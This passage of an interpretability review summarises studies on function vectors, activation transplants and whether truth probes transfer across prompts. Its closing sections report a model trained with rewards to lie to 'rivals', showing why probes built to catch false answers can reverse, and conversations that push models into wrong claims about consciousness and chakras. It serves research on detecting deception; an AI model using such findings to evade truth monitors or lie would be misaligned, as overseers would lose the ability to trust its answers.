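For sentence labelling, the same lookup, performed by the same types of head, appeared when the demonstrations were reordered, the label words were changed or a different model family was used. The numerical constants did not hold for longer prompts, and which heads mattered depended on the label words and the model family. A claim such as "some heads match the query's class to stored classes" is therefore more likely to hold for new demonstrations than "these 79 heads do it" or "this head gives matching labels 18% of its attention".

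Matching by class does not seem to occur in every few-shot task, so even the general description has limits. Bakalova and colleagues replaced the keys or query vectors in the final step with those from other valid prompts for the same task. Accuracy hardly changed in any of their five tasks, so the heads were not choosing demonstrations that resembled the query. The difference from Gao and Gao's result makes sense, because labeling a complaint requires finding the demonstrations that were also complaints, while naming the capital of Egypt requires recognizing that the task is about capitals, which an example about France shows as well as one about Kenya.

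Models can also respond differently to the same demonstrations. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, gave 17 models prompts that defined made-up word endings for two attributes, such as size and number. The prompts showed three of the four combinations on invented words and asked for the fourth. Six models strongly preferred to reuse an ending from the most similar example, eight strongly preferred the combination that followed from the definitions, and three fell in between. Model size did not explain the split, since Pythia-12B copied while Qwen3-1.7B combined the endings correctly.

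In several of these models, the heads that most favoured the copied answer on one sample of prompts also did so on another. Disabling them made copying less likely, but the models that preferred to copy still did. Finding the same heads after changing the demonstrations is therefore good evidence that their role is stable, but they may account for only a small part of the model's behaviour.

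## Moving internal states from one prompt to another

The same heads can carry different information after different prefixes, so a more direct test than comparing heads is to take an internal state from one prompt, insert it into the model's run on another prompt, and check whether the model then performs the first prompt's task.

Suppose that ablating a head stops the model from answering "Cairo" after three demonstrations, and that a probe can detect from the head's output that the task is about capitals. The head might pass the task to later components, or it might only mark where the query starts, with traces of the demonstrated capitals in its output that no later component uses. Ablation and probing would give the same results in both cases. A transplant can distinguish them, because if the head's output carries the task, adding it to a prompt that contains only "Peru →" should make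 the model answer "Lima".

*Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) found that a probe could identify the demonstrated task from the activations with 100% accuracy, but moving the activation at a single position from one prompt to another never transferred the task. Moving the activations at several positions together, about 30% of the way through the layers, transferred it 96% of the time.

### The function-vector recipe

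Todd and colleagues set out what became the standard method in 2023. For a task such as naming capitals, it has five steps:

1. Run the model on many prompts that demonstrate the task, each with its own demonstrations and query. Average each attention head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers in the demonstrations, so that France might be paired with Nairobi, and run the model on these prompts.
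3. Repeat the shuffled run with one head's output replaced by its average from step 1. The head's score is the rise in the probability of the correct answer.
4. Average the scores over prompts and tasks, keep the highest-scoring heads, and add up their average outputs for the task. The sum is the function vector.
5. Add the function vector to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers.

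In symbols, let $a_j(p)$ be the output of head $j$ on prompt $p$, and let $P_t$ be the set of prompts that demonstrate task $t$. The average output, the score on a shuffled prompt $\tilde p$ with correct answer $y$, and the function vector are

$$\bar a_j^{\,t}=\frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p\in P_t}a_j(p),\qquad s_j=f(\tilde p\mid a_j:=\bar a_j^{\,t})[y]-f(\tilde p)[y],\qquad v_t=\sum_{j\in A}\bar a_j^{\,t}$$

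where $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the probability that the model gives to $y$, and $A$ is the set of heads kept, 10 out of 448 in GPT-J.

Averaging removes whatever varies between the prompts, such as the country (Egypt or Peru). It keeps everything they share, which includes the task but also the format, the language of the answers and their one-word length.

In the GPT-J tests described earlier, the function vector raised accuracy from 39.1% to 90.8% with shuffled answers, and from 5.5% to 57.5% without demonstrations. Adding the average of the whole residual stream, without selecting heads, gave only 79.5% with shuffled answers and 9.5% without demonstrations. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the function vector raised accuracy without demonstrations from 8.2% to 83.8%. The models could already answer these queries after proper demonstrations, so the figures measure how much of that ability the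 vector restores.

The vectors had little effect in late layers, which suggests that they start a computation that later layers have to carry out. They also worked in 20 other prompt templates, where accuracy averaged 76.2% with shuffled answers and 40.0% without demonstrations, though results varied widely between templates.

### Which heads the model depends on

A successful transplant shows that the heads' outputs are enough to make the model perform a task, but not that the model depends on those heads when it reads ordinary demonstrations. Induction heads were an obvious alternative. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave every head a function-vector score and an induction score, which measures how strongly the head attends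 to the token it should copy next when a string of random tokens repeats.

The top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of function-vector heads did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the rest. But in most models the top heads of each kind ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other score, so disabling many induction heads also disables some function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the ablations but left the top 2% of function-vector heads intact when they disabled induction heads, and vice versa.

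With this rule, in models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy about as much as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads still reduced it substantially. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally. The 19 test tasks were separate from those used to score the heads.

The results differed for in-context learning in the broader sense that Olsson and colleagues use, where predictions improve as the text gets longer. On that measure, disabling induction heads did more harm in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as models got larger. The two groups measured different abilities. The ablations also don't rule out the lookup heads that Gao and Gao found in sentence labelling, since a test on repeated random tokens could miss heads that match sentences by meaning.

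Function-vector heads may have grown out of induction heads. In the Pythia models, strong induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and strong function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier on, but Yin and Steinhardt found no induction heads with high function-vector scores earlier in training.

### Building a vector from single demonstrations

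If a few heads carry the task to the end of the prompt, the next thing to explain is what each demonstration contributes. Wang and colleagues, whose weighted-sum account came up in connection with few-shot circuits, isolated one demonstration at a time by letting the last token attend only to that demonstration and the query. The function-vector heads' combined output under this restriction is the demonstration's own vector, $v_i$. They then fitted

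$$v\approx\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i v_i$$

with one set of weights for a whole batch of prompts. Each weight therefore belongs to a position, such as the third demonstration, and not to particular words. The fit explained at least 87.5% of the variance on average.

A close geometric match does not guarantee the same effect on the model, so they also inserted the reconstructed vectors into prompts without demonstrations. The reconstructions recovered most of the accuracy that the original vectors gave.

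In an ambiguous past-tense task like the one described earlier, the three demonstrations that ruled out copying received 32% of the heads' attention to demonstrations when exchange between demonstrations was blocked and 61% when it was allowed. The exchange could improve the vector by redirecting attention in this way, or by changing the values that the heads collect. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues took the query vectors and keys from either the normal run or the blocked run, did the same for the values, and measured the accuracy $F$ of the resulting vector in all four combinations. The credit due to attention is its average benefit over the two settings of the values:

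$$\phi_{\text{attention}}=\tfrac12\big[F(1,0)-F(0,0)\big]+\tfrac12\big[F(1,1)-F(0,1)\big]$$

The first number in each bracket is 1 if the queries and keys come from the normal run, and the second is 1 if the values do. Suppose accuracy is 40% when all of them come from the blocked run, 60% when only the queries and keys come from the normal run, 45% when only the values do, and 70% when all of them do. Attention (the queries and keys) is then credited with $(20+25)/2=22.5$ points of the 30-point gain, and the values with 7.5.

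In the experiments, attention usually contributed more than the values did, and more consistently. Changing the values sometimes made the vector worse. For most ambiguous tasks, though not capitalisation, replacing the demonstrations harmed the vector far more than replacing the query, so each demonstration's attention weight depends mainly on the other demonstrations.

All these vectors still come from prompts of one kind, with demonstrations in a fixed format.

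### From demonstrations to instructions

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, replaced the demonstrations with a written instruction. Both kinds of prompt end with the same lines, such as "Q: Egypt" and "A:", so only the prefix changes, but it changes much more than in most circuit studies.

The researchers had a large Llama model write instructions for about 50 tasks and used the five best for each. An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so they needed another uninformative prefix to score attention heads. They used three kinds, matched to the real instruction in length and probability: strings of unrelated tokens, passages from Wikipedia, and instructions for other tasks.

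In the best models, adding an instruction vector to a prompt with no prefix raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. The instruction-tuned Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters averaged 83% and 85% with the written instruction, so the vector recovers only part of the instruction's effect. Instruction vectors also did poorly in prompts whose demonstrations had shuffled answers, although demonstration vectors did well there.

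The two prefixes mostly led to different heads. Of the 20 highest-scoring heads for each prefix, 7 were shared in both the base and the instruction-tuned 3B models, and 4 in the two 8B models. Two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one head on average, so the mechanisms still partly overlap.

The exact counts are only a rough guide, for two reasons. First, the two sets of scores measure recovery from different uninformative prefixes. Second, instructions spread their effect over more heads than demonstrations do. In the four main Llama models, the top 20 demonstration heads scored 2.2 to 4.8 times as high on average as the top 20 instruction heads, so a list of 20 captures less of an instruction's effect. Chance in how the heads were selected is a less likely explanation for the counts, because the top instruction heads did not differ greatly between short and long instructions or between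 the three uninformative prefixes.

If the two vectors hold different information, adding both should work better than adding either alone. It did in three of the four main models. The exception was the base 8B model, where the standard layer was a poor place to add them. But adding two vectors is also a stronger intervention than adding one, so Davidson and colleagues tried adding the same vector twice as a control. For some models this worked about as well as adding both, so part of the gain comes from the stronger intervention. Doubling one vector matched the combination less often when the vectors were tested in the kind of prompt they had not been built for, which is some evidence that the two vectors also complement each other.

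Davidson and colleagues also built mixed vectors, using the heads selected with one kind of prefix and the outputs recorded with the other. Instruction heads with demonstration outputs generally worked better than demonstration heads with instruction outputs. Using unrelated or low-scoring heads gave accuracy no higher than using no vector. They conclude that instructions rely on heads that play a minor role in learning from demonstrations, while the main demonstration heads are less useful for instructions.

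The head scores support a weaker conclusion. In the instruction-tuned 8B model, instruction heads raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 0.37 percentage points when tested with demonstrations, and demonstration heads raised it by 0.19 points when tested with instructions. But the best heads for demonstrations raised it by 1.47 points, and the best heads for instructions by only 0.67. Instruction heads therefore achieved 25% of the best score for demonstrations, and demonstration heads 28% of the best score for instructions, so the asymmetry disappears. In the other three models it reverses, with demonstration heads achieving 33% to 50% of the best score for instructions and instruction heads 16% to 23% of the best score for demonstrations.

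Other components may be common to both kinds of prompt. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) describes a set of components, distinct from function-vector heads, that are active across prompting styles and whose outputs describe the task when converted into words. A model could therefore represent "capital" the same way after both prefixes and still use mostly different heads to pass the task to the end of the prompt.

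### New wordings and new kinds of answer

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) is the largest study of how well a vector transfers when the prompt is reworded. It used 12 tasks, eight templates per task, and six models (the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B). For capitals, the templates included "The capital of {X} is", "capital({X}) =" and "What is the capital of {X}?" Testing every template's vector on the other seven gave 4,032 pairs. Switching templates changes the whole prompt, including the words around the queried country.

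Nadaf did not select heads. The vector was the average residual stream after correct demonstrations minus the average without demonstrations, and the reported accuracy is the best over all layers and strengths tried. For Llama's base model, some of the results were:

| Task | Same template | Different template |
|---|---|---|
| Plural | 84.5% | 88.7% |
| Past tense | 89.2% | 79.3% |
| Antonym | 73.8% | 74.4% |
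| Country–capital | 66.5% | 63.2% |
| English–Spanish | 83.3% | 65.6% |
| Synonym | 35.7% | 31.6% |

In every model, vectors transferred between templates of different styles, such as a question and a formula, about as well as between templates of the same style. When transfer failed, the vector had usually been weak on its own template too. A vector's accuracy on its own template correlated with its accuracy on others at 0.80 to 0.93, and a few weak source templates caused the large drop for English–Spanish.

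The vectors hardly worked for some tasks, even on the original template. Vectors for spelling a word backwards reached only 3% to 39% accuracy, depending on the model. Accuracy at naming the category something belongs to was 8.5% in Llama's base model and 90.2% in Gemma's. Vectors tended to work better for tasks that a model could partly do without demonstrations, so they seem to draw out existing skills.

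The similarity between two templates' vectors was almost useless for predicting transfer. Once Nadaf took the task into account, similarity explained at most another 1.1% of the variance in transfer, so comparing vectors can't replace testing transfer by moving them.

These results don't show that the vectors carried the task, because each template already specifies it. The prompt "The capital of Egypt is" already makes clear that the answer should be a capital, so a vector could help just by making the model give a short, direct answer. Adding the antonym vector to a capital-city template would distinguish between these two possibilities.

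Nadaf also compared transplanting with decoding. The logit lens converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer directly into word predictions, as if it were the last layer. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, the vector worked but the lens did not reveal the answer at any layer of the run without the vector. For capitals in Llama's base model, the vector gave 88.0% accuracy, while the right answer was among the lens's top ten predictions at most 5.6% of the time. A small trained network could recover the answer in 5 of the 10 cases. Some of the gap between the vector and the lens may come from scoring, because an answer generated with the vector counted as correct if it appeared anywhere in the first few tokens (five, for capitals), whereas the lens was scored only on the next token.

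Transfer was much worse when the form of the answer changed. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) built vectors for seven relations, such as antonyms, from open-ended prompts in English, open-ended prompts in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions. Open-ended and multiple-choice vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular, while vectors from the same type of question had an average similarity of 0.90 (1 means the same direction).

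They then tested the vectors on prompts containing three examples of one relation followed by two English–French translations. Given "salty" after antonyms and translations, Llama 3.1 70B gave the French translation a higher probability than "sweet", which got only 2%. The antonym vector from English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The one from French prompts mostly raised the probabilities of the first syllables of French antonyms. The one from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, because the answers in those prompts began with one. Each vector carried the format of its source prompts as well as the relation, as expected from the averaging in the recipe.

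Opiełka and colleagues also looked for heads whose outputs were similar for the same relation in every format. These heads barely overlapped with the function-vector heads. Vectors built from them raised "sweet" by 49, 54 and 35 points, depending on the source format, so they transferred much more evenly than function vectors. They generally had smaller effects than function vectors when the formats matched, and almost no effect in prompts without demonstrations.

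A function vector can therefore still work when the prompt is reworded if the expected answer keeps the same form. Nadaf's templates all kept the same answer word, whereas the prompts in the other study changed the answer's language or replaced the word with an option letter.

### A head that passes every test but the last

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, asked whether single heads that look important within one prompt can carry a computation into another. The study covers instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and five kinds of question: arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. It arranges the evidence for a head's role as a ladder:

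1. Necessity: disabling the head harms one kind of question more than the others.
2. Decodability: a probe can read the kind of question or the requested operation from the head's output.
3. Repair: after the head is disabled, restoring its normal output in the same prompt undoes the damage.
4. Transfer: moving its output into a prompt that asks for a different operation makes the model perform the original one.

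The clearest case was Qwen answering questions about clock times, such as what time it is a few hours after or before a given time. Disabling five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, making it about 6.5 times less likely. The largest effect on any other kind of question was 0.486 nats. Restoring the normal output of the most important head at the prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring it at the answer positions repaired only 6%. The head seemed to help the model process the question, so it was a good candidate for carrying "add" or "subtract".

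Quirke then copied the head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209 nats, making it about 3.4 times as likely. In a control where the source prompt asked for the same operation as the target, the log-probability of the source's answer rose even more, by 1.338 nats. Unrelated candidate answers rose as well. The copied output carried something about the source prompt in general, rather than the addition operation specifically.

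This is unsurprising because the head is in the first layer, where the residual stream contains only information about individual tokens. The head can therefore only output a mixture of that information, and copying its output across the whole prompt probably also copies some of the source prompt's wording.

The study uses four controls, each of which tests a different alternative explanation:

- In the same-computation control, source and target ask for the same operation in different contexts. An equally large effect means that the head carries general context.
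- In the same-answer control, they ask for different operations that have the same answer. An equally large effect means that the transplant may be promoting a familiar answer and not an operation.
- In the same-prompt control, the target receives its own normal output. The result should not change, and if it does, the procedure itself is disturbing the model.
- In the matched-random control, the target receives a random change of the same size, which shows how much any disturbance of that size would do.

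Quirke also requires the transplant to change which answer ranks first, because a small shift in probability shows only that the head has some influence.

No head met this standard. Eight of the heads and sets of heads given the transfer test had passed the first three tests at the prompt positions, and all eight failed the transfer test. A Llama head for comparing numbers repaired 95% of the damage, but moving its output lowered the source answer's log-probability by 0.21 nats. A Mistral head for dates repaired all of the damage, but moving its output changed the source answer's log-probability by only 0.001 nats.

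Quirke ran the full set of transfer controls in only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type, with 25 questions of each type. The results from individual heads lack complete error estimates. Quirke also moved the outputs of at most five heads at a time, so the operation could be spread over more heads or depend on feed-forward networks.

A negative result also means little unless the method can detect a transferable state when one exists. Quirke ran two positive controls. In the first, a function vector raised Qwen's success on a comparison task from 26.7% to 80.0% when the prompt did not specify which comparison to make. When the prompt asked for the opposite comparison, the same vector left success at zero.

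The second used a two-layer transformer trained to add or subtract depending on a cue. In one of three training runs, the model stored the operation compactly at the cue, and adding a vector there made the model switch to the other operation 94% of the time, up from 4%. The best random control reached 33%. The other two runs formed no such compact state, so they provided no test of the method.

Neither control matches the main experiment, which moved attention-head outputs in a large model whose prompt stated a different operation. Quirke therefore does not conclude that transferable states are absent. In a further test in Qwen, Quirke added a direction that separated plus from minus in expressions like $(a+b)\times c$, and the model switched to the other operation in 0 of 32 attempts each way. That result makes a switch rate above about 11% unlikely, but this test also lacked a matching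 control, since it had no positive control at the same layer.

### Writing a task and overriding one

A transplant can either write a task into a prompt that leaves the task open, such as a bare "Egypt →", or override a task that the prompt already states. Separating these two uses helps make sense of the successes and failures. Most tests of function vectors involve writing, as does Wessel's transfer of head outputs into prompts without demonstrations. Quirke's main tests involve overriding. In the Qwen control, the same vector succeeds at writing a task but fails at overriding one.

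The architecture suggests why overriding a stated task is harder. Adding a vector at the last token leaves the prefix's keys and values in place, so heads in later layers can still attend to the original instruction. Similarly, replacing a few heads' outputs leaves the other heads carrying the target prompt's own task. In a prompt with no stated task, the inserted vector has no other task to compete with.

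Overriding can work if the experimenter replaces enough of what the prefix stored. In Gao and Gao's label swap, for example, copying the values at all the label tokens produced most of the change in the answer, even though the mappings in the two prompts were opposite.

Even an added vector sometimes overrides the prompt. When Todd and colleagues added their antonym vector to GPT-J on the prompt "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", the model's rate of producing antonyms rose from 2.4% to 52.7%. GPT-J may follow a stated task less strictly than Quirke's models do because it has had no instruction tuning. The "salty" prompt is an intermediate case because it demonstrated both antonyms and translation, so the vector only had to change which task the model followed.

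A vector that works in an empty prompt contains information that the model can use to do the task, but the model may depend on other components when an instruction states the task. A state that fails to override an instruction may still carry the task. To test this, an experimenter would need a positive control, which is a state known to override that kind of instruction in the same model. None exists yet for the heads that Quirke tested.

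## Truth probes read after a different instruction or conversation

Researchers can use probes to test transfer between prefixes without altering anything inside the model. They fit a probe on activations from one kind of prompt, then apply it unchanged to activations from another. Much of this work is about truth, because a probe that could detect from a model's activations whether a statement is true would help catch false answers, but only if it also worked after prefixes it was not fitted on.

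### Fitting a truth direction

To fit a truth probe, a researcher runs the model on labelled statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France" (true) and "The city of Paris is in Australia" (false), and records the residual stream at the last token in one layer. The simplest truth direction is the difference between the two averages:

$$w=\bar h_{\text{true}}-\bar h_{\text{false}}$$

Logistic regression, the other common method, chooses the $w$ that best predicts the labels. With either method, the probe scores a new statement with activation $h$ by computing $w\cdot h$, and a higher score means "more likely true". Researchers usually report the AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe gets 1, guessing gets 0.5, and a probe that ranks every false statement above every true one gets 0.

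When the same statements follow a new prefix, let $v$ be the difference between the true and false averages, and $\theta$ the angle between $v$ and the old direction. The gap that the old probe measures between true and false statements is

$$w\cdot v=\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert\cos\theta$$

Suppose $w$, scaled to length 1, is $(1,0)$ and $v$ was $(2,0)$ before the prefix, so the gap is 2. If the prefix rotates $v$ by 60 degrees, to about $(1,1.73)$, the gap falls to 1. A rotation of 90 degrees reduces it to 0, and the old probe performs at chance, although true and false statements are as far apart as before and a new probe could separate them. If $v$ shrinks to $(0.5,0)$, the gap is 0.5, and the old probe still ranks true statements above false ones unless statements vary so much that the two groups overlap. If $v$ reverses to $(-2,0)$, the old probe ranks false statements above true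 ones. A low AUROC after a new prefix therefore doesn't show that the model has stopped representing truth.

### A premise before the statement

Some prefixes should change a truth probe's reading because they contain evidence about the statement. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) paired premises with hypotheses. For example, one premise describes a picture as "Four children are playing in some water", and the hypothesis is "The children are wet". The prompt labels each sentence "correct" or "incorrect", and the team read the probe at that label. They tested Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and two versions of OLMo-7B.

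On school science questions, a logistic-regression probe fitted on Llama 2 7B without premises gave hypotheses an average probability of 0.50 when they stood alone. The average rose to 0.78 after a supporting premise and fell to 0.24 after a contradicting one, so the probe's direction was sensitive to evidence in the prompt even without premises in the fitting data. A probe fitted on prompts with premises responded more strongly, with averages of 0.92 and 0.10.

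Premises that should have made no difference also changed the readings. Schouten and colleagues divided the size of each such change by the size of the change the real premise caused for the same hypothesis. For the probe fitted without premises, the average ratio was 1.04 when random characters replaced the premise and 0.90 when an unrelated premise did. Fitting with premises reduced these to 0.52 and 0.58. The ratios ignore the direction of the change, and a real premise that had little effect can inflate them, although the averages exclude the most extreme cases. Even so, a change in a truth probe's reading after new text is weak evidence that the text changed what the model represents as true.

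Schouten and colleagues also tested how the probes respond when the prompt calls a supporting premise incorrect. This label should make the hypothesis less likely if the model uses it, but have no effect if the model relies only on its own representation of the premise. In OLMo's later layers, probe readings depended more on the label in the instruction-tuned version than in the base version. The researchers suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true.

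In their causal test, they shifted the activations of supporting and contradicting premises towards "false" along a truth direction in layers 8 to 14 of Llama 2 13B, then read the hypothesis along the same direction. The probe gave supported hypotheses a lower probability of being true and contradicted ones a higher probability, as expected if the model uses the premise's position on this direction to assess the hypothesis. The largest change was about ten percentage points, so the direction accounts for at most part of the inference. The test also measured only the probe's reading, which can change without changing the model's answer.

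### Asking the model to judge the statement

An instruction adds no evidence about whether a statement is true, so adding one should not change the output of a probe that detects only truth. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) compared bare statements with the same statements in a prompt that begins "Is the following correct?" and ends with "Answer:". They fitted probes in every layer of four models, on facts about cities, statements that require counting cities, and arithmetic.

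In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probe directions from the two kinds of prompt had low similarity in the early and middle layers. For simple facts, they were almost perpendicular. For arithmetic and counting, their similarity rose in the last layers. Random variation in fitting the probes probably doesn't explain the low similarity, because probes from several differently worded instructions were highly similar to one another.

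A probe can still transfer when the directions differ, so Poulis and colleagues also fitted probes on bare statements and tested them on the instructed prompts. For arithmetic, performance declined but did not collapse. For simple facts and their negations, it dropped sharply in particular layers, and for counting statements the performance gap was large throughout.

The instructed prompt adds a question before the statement and "Answer:" after it, and the team ran controls to separate their effects. Ending the prompt with a full stop instead of a colon made almost no difference, so the identity of the last token was not responsible. In the only comparison that changed just the prefix, the team removed "Answer" and kept "Is the following correct?" in front of the statement. The truth directions were again highly similar to those from bare statements.

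Most of the rotation therefore depends on reading the model at the point where it has to answer. In another control, the team put a meaningless sentence ("Green table running bright.") before the statement and kept "Answer:" after it. The resulting directions had low similarity to those from the bare statement in most layers, though higher than with a real instruction.

The instruction improved transfer between tasks when "Answer:" was present. With the instruction, probes fitted on two-step arithmetic reached an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple facts in layer 25, while the same kind of probe transferred only weakly on bare statements. The meaningless sentence gave no such improvement.

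### How far context turns the direction

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured rotation and size directly. They instructed a model either to support or to refute a statement, and recorded the activation just before its first output token. Whichever response agreed with the facts counted as true. For statement $k$, the truth vector $v_k$ is the true activation minus the false one. With $c$ for "context" and $nc$ for "no context", the two measures are

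$$\theta_k=\arccos\frac{v_{k,c}\cdot v_{k,nc}}{\lVert v_{k,c}\rVert\,\lVert v_{k,nc}\rVert},\qquad r_k=\frac{\lVert v_{k,c}\rVert^2}{\lVert v_{k,nc}\rVert^2}$$

The contexts included fact-checking articles, film synopses and legal texts, and the four models had between 3 and 12 billion parameters. In all four, the vectors with and without context were nearly perpendicular in the early layers, where probes could hardly detect truth. The angle between them shrank in the middle layers but never reached zero. It was smallest near layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B and between layers 20 and 25 in the two smaller models, then levelled off or grew again. Context that contradicted what a model had learned in training turned the vector further than context that agreed with it.

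Changes in size were modest. In the final layer, the average ratio ranged from 0.85 to 1.34 across models and datasets, and it was usually above 1. (The formula squares the lengths, but the paper also describes the ratio as one of distances, so 1.34 could mean a vector 34% longer or 16% longer.)

Much of the rotation occurs regardless of the context's content. In Llama, a passage contradicting the model's knowledge turned the vector 13 to 22 degrees further than irrelevant or random text did. In Qwen3-4B, relevant film synopses turned it 2 to 12 degrees less than random text did.

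These measures may not be about truth. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" for a statement would reverse both of its vectors but leave the angle and the ratio unchanged. The study measures how context changes the difference between preparing to support a statement and preparing to refute it. Adarsh and colleagues found that steering along their vectors reliably flips the model's output, but this would be expected whether the vectors represent truth or the difference between supporting and refuting.

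### Opposite day

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the most striking reversals. The Google DeepMind team mainly studied the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B. They asked it yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, then added "Yes" and "No" in turn and read the residual stream at that word. The probe therefore scored both answers to every question, whichever one the model would have chosen. "Yes" was correct for half the questions, so the probe could not succeed just by telling the two words apart.

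They summarised the results with a margin. If $\phi(q,a)$ is the probe's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, and $a_i^+$ and $a_i^-$ are the right and wrong answers to question $i$, then

$$\text{margin}=\sum_i\left(\phi(q_i,a_i^+)-\phi(q_i,a_i^-)\right)$$

The margin is the sum, over the questions, of the right answer's score minus the wrong answer's score. If the probe gives the right answer to one question a score of 3 and the wrong answer −2, that question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores after a conversation are −1 and 2, it adds −3. A shift that affects both answers equally cancels out, so the margin can become negative only if the probe scores the wrong answer higher on at least one question, though not necessarily on all of them.

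The first test used a short script in which the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The model's scripted reply plays along by denying that it is opposite day, and two questions with wrong answers follow. A probe fitted on questions with no earlier text separated right from wrong answers cleanly. The announcement weakened this separation considerably, and after the two wrong answers it reversed, with a negative margin. A probe for ethical questions also reversed. Both kinds of probe reversed in Qwen3 14B too, though with more noise.

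Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the probe had learned to detect the answer the model treats as appropriate, which is nearly always the true answer in ordinary prompts but the false one on opposite day. They therefore refitted the probe on general questions with and without the opposite-day script, labelling every answer by whether it was factually true. A direction that tracked only the appropriate answer would get half of the fitting data wrong.

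### Conversations that reverse the refitted probe

The team used this refitted probe while replaying two conversations that Gemma had not written. In one, which had already been published, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a chatbot explains the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The team appended test questions after each exchange, so only the prefix changed.

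The margin for general facts stayed roughly the same throughout both conversations. For questions about the conversation's own topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?", it became negative. The accuracy of the model's answers followed a similar pattern:

| Questions | No earlier text | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
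| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

People can dispute the right answers to some questions about consciousness, and the team chose the chakras conversation partly because its answers are less ambiguous. The reversal appeared in nearly all layers where the probe could detect factuality. It also appeared when Gemma produced its own side of the consciousness conversation, so replaying someone else's script did not cause it.

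The readings could change back quickly. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the topic margin swung back and forth depending on whose turn it was. When the team added to the chakras conversation an exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies, the topic margin moved much of the way back but stayed below zero. The margin for general facts also shrank, which the team had not expected.

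Stories changed the readings much less than the conversations did. After Gemma appeared to have written a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, its readings on related questions barely changed. A story about a language model with Gemma's name becoming conscious had somewhat more effect. The smaller 12B version of Gemma 3 showed similar but weaker reversals, while the 4B version showed little reliable change, perhaps because it is worse at using a long context.

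Lampinen and colleagues interpret these results as role play. On their account, the activations reflect the role the model is currently playing, and the conversation does not change what the model knows. An argument makes the model alternate between two roles, whereas a story is openly fiction and doesn't require the model to adopt its claims. The experiments fit this account but do not establish it. They cover few conversations and do not identify the mechanism. They also measure activations after the answer has appeared, so they can't show that the direction influences what the model says.

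The team did intervene on a different direction, which they fitted just before the answer. Steering along it pushed the model towards "yes", as expected, on chakras questions with no earlier text, but towards "no" after the chakras conversation. On consciousness questions, the effect was much the same with and without the conversation.

### Confusing truth with the prescribed answer

In September 2026, eight months after that study, Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, worked out how a truth probe can reverse while the truth remains easy to read from the activations. The argument uses a simple game. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a speaker asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite, so there are four cases:

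| Speaker | True bit | Prescribed answer | Do the two labels agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Ally | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | No |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | No |

On prompts from allies, the model is supposed to be honest, so the prescribed answer is always the true bit. A researcher who fits a probe only on these prompts gets the same probe whether the labels are called "true bit" or "prescribed answer". Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. On prompts from rivals, the two labels are opposites, so a probe that has picked up the prescribed answer will rank the true bits backwards. On those prompts, any such probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer add up to exactly 1, so an AUROC of 0.01 for truth means an AUROC of 0.99 for the prescribed answer.

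Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, a probe fitted on ally prompts had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival prompts across three training runs. A probe fitted on both kinds of prompt, with true bits as labels, scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true bit could still be read from them. The second probe was fitted on about twice as many examples, including labelled lies, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from separating the two labels.

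Aliasing can lead to a reversal but does not always do so. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, and their probes fitted on ally prompts scored 0.815 and 0.969 on rival prompts.

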